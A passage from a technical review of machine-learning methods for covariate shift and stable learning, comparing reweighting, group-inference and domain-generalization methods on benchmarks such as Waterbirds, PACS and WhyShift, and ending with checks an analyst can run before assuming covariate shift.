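Because w depends only on x, it cancels out of P(Y | X), as it does in independence-driven reweighting, so every simulated environment is a covariate shift of the training data. The method needs neither training data from several environments nor weights that make the covariates independent.

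The theory concerns a linear model that omits a nonlinear term g(S). He et al. prove that V's coefficient varies more across the random environments than S's, so a penalty on variation favours S. They assume that the weights do not change the variances or correlations of the covariates, and that the average of V·g(S) varies more than the average of S·g(S).

The second assumption does nearly all the work. If S and V have variance 1 and correlation ρ, the variance of V's coefficient exceeds that of S's coefficient by

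(Var(E_w[V g(S)]) − Var(E_w[S g(S)])) / (1 − ρ²).

This is positive exactly when the second assumption holds. The theorem therefore restates the assumption in terms of coefficients, but doesn't explain why V should be the less stable variable. Random weights also cannot create combinations of S and V that are missing from the training data.

In simulations, all the methods were trained on data from a single source and tested in ten environments. The table gives the average error, with the stability error in brackets.

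| Method | 10 covariates | 30 covariates |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.577 (0.442) | 0.588 (0.491) |
| DRO | 0.506 (0.303) | 0.572 (0.269) |
| JTT | 0.563 (0.426) | 0.592 (0.495) |
| DWR | 0.517 (0.330) | 0.557 (0.459) |
| SRDO | 0.594 (0.459) | 0.588 (0.491) |
| Heterogeneous Risk Minimization | 0.504 (0.079) | 0.430 (0.137) |
| EIIL | 0.476 (0.084) | 0.415 (0.127) |
| Clusters of similar inputs | 0.491 (0.263) | 0.438 (0.135) |
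| Random weights | 0.423 (0.075) | 0.416 (0.128) |

Random weights did best with 10 covariates and about as well as EIIL with 30. The methods that compare environments did much better than JTT and the two reweighting methods, DWR and SRDO. Even simple clustering of the inputs, which ignores the outcome, worked fairly well. These results support using covariates to create environments. However, the simulations come from the developers of the random-weight method and use data built to have clearly separate S and V.

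### Recent methods and the labels they still use

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji et al., 2026) builds on the same idea as JTT but keeps the division of the samples in the final model. Its neural classification tree sends correctly classified samples to an "easy" branch of their class and misclassified ones to a "hard" branch. It then learns to predict the branch as well as the class, and can repeat the division. At test time, the predicted branch gives the class and indicates which hidden group the input resembles.

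Suppose the background matches the bird in 95% of the training images and the first model follows the background 98% of the time. Then errors on the mismatched groups make up 0.98 × 0.05 = 4.9% of the images and errors on the matched groups make up 0.02 × 0.95 = 1.9%, so 72% of the errors come from the mismatched groups. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot isolate a minority group whose features are easy to learn. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) instead uses a model's uncertainty to detect its reliance on spurious features.

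In the comparison by Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, group DRO uses group labels in both training and validation. JTT, EIIL, Correct-n-Contrast and deep feature reweighting use them only in validation. ERM, the classification tree, GEORGE and ExMap use none. GEORGE clusters a network's features, while ExMap clusters maps of the image regions behind each prediction. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 88.0% for the tree, 76.2% for GEORGE and 92.5% for ExMap, compared with 86.7% for JTT. Good results on this benchmark therefore no longer require explicit group labels.

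However, the Waterbirds validation set is balanced across the groups, whereas only 5% of the training images have a mismatched background. Choosing a method's settings on that set uses information about the shift, even if nobody labels the groups. An analyst who can validate only on a random part of her training data does not have that information.

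## Results on real tables and images

In a simulation, the researcher sets P(Y | X) to be the same in every environment. On real data, P(Y | X) can change, and a method designed only for covariate shift can fail for that reason. A method can also beat ordinary training for reasons unrelated to covariate shift. Real-data results are therefore hard to interpret without checking which kind of shift occurred. None of the stable-learning papers discussed below describes such a check in its main text.

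### House prices, advertisements and incomes

Shen and colleagues tested SRDO on predicting the prices of houses sold in King County, USA, between May 2014 and May 2015. The 16 covariates included the number of bedrooms, floor area and year of construction. They grouped the houses by construction date into six periods of about twenty years, trained on those built from 1900 to 1919, and tested on all six groups.

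Every method did worse on newer houses. SRDO combined with least squares had the lowest average error and was the most stable. It did about as well as the other methods in the first two periods and much better in the last four. Shen and colleagues plot these results without giving exact numbers.

They chose the competing methods' settings by cross-validation on the oldest houses, so the tuning used no information about newer houses. But the competitors were all linear models, namely least squares, the lasso and three methods related to the lasso. The test doesn't show whether SRDO would beat a random forest or another flexible model, which many analysts would use to predict house prices.

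The split also breaks the support condition. The year of construction is a covariate, so a house built in 1950 has an input that could not occur in the training data. Dropping the year could restore the overlap, but P(Y | X) might then change, since buyers may pay more for the same floor area in a newer house. The result suggests that reweighting helps a linear model extrapolate, but it doesn't test the theorems about covariate shift.

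The second test by Shen and colleagues has the same problem. They used data from September 2015 on whether users of WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, liked or disliked advertisements. Each user had 56 features, including age, number of friends and type of phone. They trained on users in their twenties and tested on five age groups, and again chose settings by cross-validation on the training group.

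Shen and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen "like" above a randomly chosen "dislike". SRDO generally helped when the age difference was large, but the overall gain was moderate. They suggest that the covariates were less collinear than in the housing data, which left less error for reweighting to remove. P(Y | X) could easily differ here too, because people of different ages may react differently to the same advertisement.

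#### Averaged weights on census data

Yu and colleagues used the same house prices to test SAWA, which averages several sets of sample weights. They trained on the first period and tested on the other five, and averaging helped in most cases.

They also used Adult, an old collection of census records, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They divided the records into ten groups by race and sex, trained on white women, and tested on the other nine. Averaging helped most in the five groups of men.

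Their largest test used newer census data to predict five things: employment, income, change of address, public health insurance and travel time. They trained on either Alabama or South Carolina and tested on the other 49 states. Averaging improved every reweighting method on every task.

These improvements are relative to the same reweighting methods without averaging, which is a weaker result than improving on ordinary training. Yu and colleagues present the real-data results as graphs. In the main text, they describe how they chose settings for the synthetic data, using held-out training samples, but not for the real data.

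There is some indirect evidence about the kind of shift in these tests. Liu, Wang and colleagues, in their study of shifts in tabular data, use a measure called relative regret:

relative regret = (target error of the model trained on source data) / (lowest target error for that class of model) − 1.

If a model trained elsewhere errs on 30% of the target population and the best model of its kind errs on 20%, the relative regret is 0.5. In Adult, a model trained on white men had a small relative regret on non-white women. This suggests that the relation between covariates and income is largely the same in those two groups, so Adult may be close to a covariate shift. The relation changed much more between states, although no model was trained on Alabama or South Carolina.

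### StableNet on images

P(Y | X) is more likely to stay fixed for images than for tables. Liu, Wang and colleagues note that people usually label an image by looking at it, so the pixels contain most of the necessary information. A table of incomes, by contrast, always leaves out much of what determines income.

Zhang and colleagues tested StableNet, which reweights training images to make a network's features less dependent, on four collections:

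- PACS has seven kinds of object in photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches.
- VLCS has five kinds of object from four older collections of photographs.
- NICO has 19 categories, each in ten contexts, such as "on grass" or "running".
- MNIST-M has handwritten digits on backgrounds cropped from photographs.

In the classic setting, the network trains on similar amounts of data from three domains and is tested on the fourth. In the unbalanced setting, one training domain is much larger than the others. In the flexible setting, the domains differ by class, so birds may appear in trees and fish in water, and each class is tested in a domain absent from its training images. The adversarial setting also puts the background that usually accompanies one digit in training behind a different digit in the test.

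The table gives accuracy in percent. Where the domains are unbalanced, their ratio is 5:1:1 for PACS, VLCS and NICO. "ERM" is the same network with ordinary training.

| Setting | Data | ERM | StableNet | A strong rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | PACS | 79.9 | 84.7 | 85.2 (RSC) |
| Classic | VLCS | 72.5 | 77.7 | 76.2 (DG-MMLD) |
| Unbalanced | PACS | 72.9 | 79.7 | 76.1 (RSC) |
| Unbalanced | VLCS | 61.5 | 68.0 | 64.5 (JiGen) |
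| Unbalanced and flexible | PACS | 39.0 | 45.1 | 42.7 (DG-MMLD) |
| Unbalanced and flexible | VLCS | 73.8 | 79.2 | 79.0 (DG-MMLD) |
| Unbalanced and flexible | NICO | 51.7 | 59.8 | 57.6 (RSC) |
| Unbalanced, flexible and adversarial | MNIST-M | 83.8 | 87.9 | 86.1 (DG-MMLD) |

None of the competing methods in the table needs domain labels. RSC trains the network without the features it relies on most, DG-MMLD infers domains by clustering, and JiGen also trains the network to solve jigsaw puzzles. In the classic setting on PACS, StableNet also beat four methods that did use domain labels, the best of which scored 81.7%.

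StableNet beat ERM by 4 to 8 points in every row. On MNIST-M, its advantage grew as the misleading correlation became stronger. With random backgrounds, StableNet scored 97.4% and ERM scored 96.9%. When a single background accounted for 95% of each digit's training images, StableNet scored 75.5% and ERM scored 66.1%. We would expect this pattern if reweighting reduces reliance on the background.

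On NICO, Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that removes only linear correlations between features. It did worse than the full method, which fits the theoretical argument that linear decorrelation is not enough.

These results are good but hard to interpret, because Zhang and colleagues do not check whether P(Y | X) stays the same between training and test, and most of the tests violate the support condition. For example, a network trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons is tested on sketches, which are unlike anything in its training data. In the flexible and adversarial settings, the test combines classes with domains that never occurred together in training. StableNet may still help in such cases, but the theory of independence weights doesn't explain why, since reweighting can't add images that are missing from the training data.

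The size of the advantage over ERM is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues used fixed training schedules and, for most competing methods, the originally published settings. They do not describe a rule for choosing StableNet's settings, or any search for better ERM settings. Each result is an average of only three runs.

The data split may also affect the results. On PACS, ERM scored 78.1% when the domain ratio was 3:1:1 but 75.5% when it was 2:1:1, although the second mixture is more even and should be easier. StableNet beat ERM at both ratios, by 4.4 and 4.9 points.

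#### Ordinary training with better settings

Careful tuning can improve performance as much as a new method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz created DomainBed, a benchmark for comparing domain generalization methods trained under common conditions. According to Liu, Wang and colleagues' summary of the result, carefully implemented and tuned ERM still outperformed the leading methods on average. This is more striking because those methods mostly had domain labels.

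The 2021 comparison with a lightly tuned ResNet-18, a small network by current standards, is weak evidence that StableNet would help an analyst today. Still, even a well-tuned ERM might not match StableNet, particularly in the unbalanced settings.

### Splitting a performance drop between two causes

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) proposes a method that estimates how much of a model's drop in performance in a new environment comes from each kind of shift. The method requires labelled data from both environments. It compares the model's loss in the two environments on a shared distribution of inputs, so any remaining difference must come from a change in P(Y | X).

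Let P be the source distribution, on which the model trained, and Q the target distribution. Let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's expected loss at input x in each. The shared distribution S has a density proportional to

p(x)q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)],

which is high only where both environments have many samples. The drop in performance then splits into three terms:

E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P]
= (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P])
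+ E_S[R_Q − R_P]
+ (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]).

The first term is the drop in performance from moving from the source mix to the shared mix, where hard but familiar inputs may be more common. The second is the drop due to the change in P(Y | X). The third is the drop from moving from the shared mix to the target mix, which includes inputs that were rare or absent in training. The first and third terms together are the part due to covariate shift.

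For example, suppose a model predicts that everyone is well. In the source population, 80% of people are young, and 10% of the young and 40% of the old are ill, so the model's error is 16%. In the target population, 80% are old and the risks have risen to 15% and 45%, so its error is 39%. The shared distribution is half young and half old, which gives an error of 25% with the source risks and 30% with the target risks. The error therefore rises by 9 points from source to shared ages, 5 points from source to target risks, and 9 points from shared to target ages. Of the 23-point increase, 18 points come from the change in ages and 5 from the change in risk.

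If age is the only covariate, no method could have avoided any of the 23-point drop in this example. Neither age group has a risk above 50% in either population, so predicting that everyone is well is still the best possible rule, and the relative regret is zero. A large drop due to covariate shift may only mean that the new population is harder to predict, so the regret is worth calculating too.

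In practice, the shared distribution comes from a classifier that learns to tell source from target inputs. Its predicted probabilities determine each sample's weight. Liu, Wang and colleagues report that the conclusions are not very sensitive to the exact choice of shared distribution.

The method can't compare P(Y | X) where the two populations' inputs don't overlap. If P(Y | X) changes for inputs that occur almost only in the target population, the method includes the loss on those inputs in the third term and counts it as covariate shift. It may understate changes in P(Y | X) when the two populations differ greatly.

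### How common covariate shift is in real tables

Liu, Wang and colleagues applied this method in WhyShift, a benchmark built from five datasets on American residents, traffic accidents and taxi rides. They measured how much the accuracy of XGBoost, a widely used decision-tree method, dropped from source to target in 169 pairs of populations.

They looked closely at the pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In 87.2% of these, changes in P(Y | X) explained more than half of the drop, and in 70.2% they explained more than 60% of it. (Their introduction gives 80% for the share of large drops that were mainly due to P(Y | X).)

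The table shows the seven cases selected for closer study. The last column is the total drop multiplied by the share that did not come from P(Y | X).

| Task | Source and target | Drop in points | Share from P(Y \| X) | Points from covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.0 |
| Income over $50,000 | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 1.1 |
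| Changed address | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 1.5 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 6.3 |
| Severe traffic accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 8.6 |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 5.6 |
| Income over $50,000 | Younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 11.2 |

They created the last case by reversing the proportions of younger and older people, because none of the natural shifts they studied was a nearly pure covariate shift.

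This is strong evidence against assuming covariate shift by default when moving a model to a new place. In Puerto Rico, for instance, the mix of race and sex was similar to California's, but 10.6% of people earned more than $50,000, compared with 41.1% in California. A method that protects against changes in the mix of inputs can do little about this difference in income.

Covariate shift still mattered in the study, causing more than 5 points of the drop in four of the seven cases, including three natural ones. In the New York data, it caused most of the drop over time. An analyst who plans to use a model in the same place for several years may therefore have better reason to assume covariate shift than one who plans to move it to another country.

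The 169 pairs are also less varied than one might expect, because they come from only six source populations. For example, 50 of them use California incomes as the source. Liu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that other fields, such as medicine, may have different patterns.

#### When accuracy at home predicts accuracy elsewhere

The kind of shift also affects how well an analyst can choose a model from source data alone. Liu, Wang and colleagues ran 22 algorithms with 200 settings each and compared their source and target accuracy. Source accuracy explained 84% of the variation in target accuracy in the artificial age shift, 19% in the shift from California to Puerto Rico, and 4% for accidents in Oregon.

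The age-shift result counts against the case for stable learning. If the more accurate models had relied heavily on misleading covariates, they should have done worse on older people, but they usually did better. This is only one case, and the age shift was not designed to reverse any correlation. But it suggests that the reversals in the usual simulations may be harsher than many real covariate shifts.

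*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) points out that distribution shift in tables has received little attention compared with shift in images and text. Its benchmark has 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks in areas such as finance, education and healthcare. The study found a linear trend between accuracy on the source and target distributions, with models that did better on the source also tending to do better on the target.

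This looks inconsistent with WhyShift, where the relation was often weak. The two studies use different tasks and models, and a benchmark can have an overall trend even when the trend is weak in some of its tasks. It's hard to say how much of the disagreement comes from the type of shift until someone applies the same decomposition to both studies.

TableShift also found that the drop in accuracy was strongly related to changes in the distribution of the outcome, P(Y). If the share of positive outcomes in a new population differs a lot from the training share, analysts should expect a larger drop. This relationship doesn't identify the cause of the drop, because P(Y) can change under covariate shift, label shift or concept shift.

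### Whether robust methods beat ordinary ones on these tables

WhyShift includes one stable-learning method, DWR, which uses sample weights to remove linear correlations. Liu, Wang and colleagues grouped DWR with JTT and four methods that balance classes or groups, and combined each with XGBoost. As a group, these methods did not clearly improve on XGBoost alone, whether the shift was mainly in P(X) or in P(Y | X).

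This is probably the most relevant independent test of stable learning on real tables, but it isn't decisive. The theory behind DWR concerns linear regression, while XGBoost can represent curves and interactions, so it needs the weights less. Most of the shifts also violated DWR's main assumption. The artificial age shift is the fairest test for DWR, and the group showed no clear advantage there either.

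WhyShift isn't entirely independent, since Peng Cui co-wrote both it and the main papers on stable learning. But any bias from this would presumably favour stable learning, which makes the negative result more credible.

Distributionally robust optimization, which trains for the worst case in a set of distributions, was competitive in three of the seven cases and did worse in the others. Its performance depended heavily on the settings. Tree-based methods such as XGBoost had high target accuracy in six of the seven cases. But their accuracy fell about as much between source and target as that of other methods, so they probably did well because they fitted the source data better.

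TableShift found a similar trade-off, in which robust methods could reduce the gap between source and target accuracy but also lowered source accuracy. A smaller gap is of little use by itself. For example, a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% is still better in the new population than one that stays at 74%.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) extended WhyShift in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, last revised in August 2025. The revised version covers eight datasets, 172 pairs of populations and 45 methods, with 90,000 combinations of method and settings. They again found that changes in P(Y | X) were the most common kind of shift, and that robust methods did no better than ordinary ones.

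The choice of base model and the way hyperparameters were chosen affected the performance of distributionally robust methods more than the shape or size of the set of distributions they guard against. It therefore makes sense for an analyst with limited time to try a better base model before a more sophisticated robust objective.

#### Reweighting on industrial data

More recent work still often assumes covariate shift without testing for it. In *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume that P(Y | X) is fixed, that the training data mix several environments, and that the test environments are unknown. They used four industrial datasets: gas sensor readings, simulated engine data, truck records and railway compressor data.

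Without extra data, ordinary importance weights raised accuracy only from 64.8% to 66.0% on the gas data and from 90.8% to 91.0% on the truck data. The small gains are not surprising, because these weights match the training data to a validation set, which may itself differ from the test data. Independence weighting, by contrast, doesn't need a validation set that resembles the test data.

Cao and colleagues' full method generates synthetic samples and weights them by cluster, so that samples in reliable but sparse clusters count for more. It reached 69.1% accuracy on the gas data and 92.6% on the truck data. On the gas data, the synthetic samples alone accounted for 3.2 of the 4.3 points gained. Combining those samples with importance weights instead lowered accuracy to 62.4%, below that of ordinary training.

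Two issues limit confidence in these results. If the gas sensors drift, the same reading can come from different gases at different times, so P(Y | X) would change. The regression figures are also hard to reconcile. On the engine data, the mean squared error fell by only 1.2%, but R², the share of variance the model explains, rose from 0.82 to 0.87. On a fixed test set, such a small reduction in error should leave R² at about 0.82.

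### Large pretrained models

TabPFN is a pretrained tabular foundation model that makes predictions for a new table from labelled examples given as input. Wan and colleagues found that removing irrelevant covariates still helped it, but their tests had no distribution shift.

Pretraining does not solve the problem of a changing P(Y | X). *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y\|X-Shifts* (2024) compares methods under such changes, using TabPFN with 1,024 labelled source samples as one baseline. It notes that source examples are of limited use if the relation between X and Y is different in the target, and reports that language models' predictions without any examples were unreliable across targets. Its own method represents each table row with a language model's internal features and then adapts the predictor to the target.

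*Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (2024) instead adapts the foundation model itself to shifts over time. This seems promising when the samples are dated, because past changes can carry information about later ones. An analyst whose merged file has no dates can't use that information.

On images, pretraining has made ERM harder for specialized methods to beat. On Office-Caltech, for example, ERM on a pretrained network clearly beat the importance-weighting method of Jiao and colleagues when the Amazon images were the target. ERM made few errors there, which left little for reweighting to improve.

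Kumar's results on Waterbirds show that ordinary training can still do much worse than training on rebalanced data when the data contain a strong misleading correlation and the shift is close to a pure covariate shift. An analyst deciding whether to use stable learning should compare it with a well-tuned pretrained network on a shift of this kind.

### What to check before assuming covariate shift

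Liu, Wang and colleagues suspect that P(Y | X) changes in tabular data mainly because variables are missing. An analyst can look for missing variables before seeing any target data, by asking what determines the outcome and whether her table records it.

She can also divide her own records by admission date or postcode, which even a merged file without hospital names may contain. For example, she can train on the earlier records, test on the later ones, and split any drop in accuracy as described above. If P(Y | X) has already changed within her data, she has little reason to expect it to stay fixed afterwards. Finding no change is only mildly reassuring, because the next change may be of a different kind.

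Another check is to add the date or place to the model as a covariate. Under covariate shift, the environment doesn't improve the best prediction once X is known, so a clear improvement on held-out data suggests that P(Y | X) differs between environments. This check requires a flexible model. In the earlier 90/10 mixture, giving each environment its own coefficient for V would reduce the linear model's error from 0.244 to 0.100, even though P(Y | X) is the same in both environments.

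If unlabelled target inputs are available, the analyst can train a classifier to distinguish them from the training inputs. If the classifier succeeds almost perfectly, the two populations hardly overlap, and methods that assume common support are unreliable. If it does no better than chance, the inputs have probably not changed much, but P(Y | X) may still have changed. *Explanation Shift* (2023) likewise argues that monitoring inputs and predictions is not enough to detect a harmful change.

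Only labelled target data can establish a model's error on the target, but even a small sample is useful. If the error rate is near 20%, 100 labelled cases estimate it with a standard error of 4 percentage points, and 400 cases reduce the standard error to 2 points. Samples of this size are enough to detect many of the performance drops in WhyShift, though measuring how much each cause contributes to a drop takes more data.

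The same sample can help choose a model. Liu, Wang and colleagues compared several ways of choosing settings for models trained in California and applied to Puerto Rico. Three rules that used only Californian data, including one that chose the model with the best accuracy in its worst subgroup, gave similar results. Choosing settings on labelled data from Puerto Rico considerably improved tree-based and distributionally robust methods, but did little for the group that contains DWR.

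The choice of which cases to label also matters. Liu, Wang and colleagues fitted one model to each population on the shared mix of inputs and used a small decision tree to find where the two models disagreed most. Adding 250 labelled people from that region of the inputs to the training data improved accuracy in Puerto Rico more than adding 250 chosen at random. The analyst needs some labelled target data to find the region, so this works only after a trial period in the new population.
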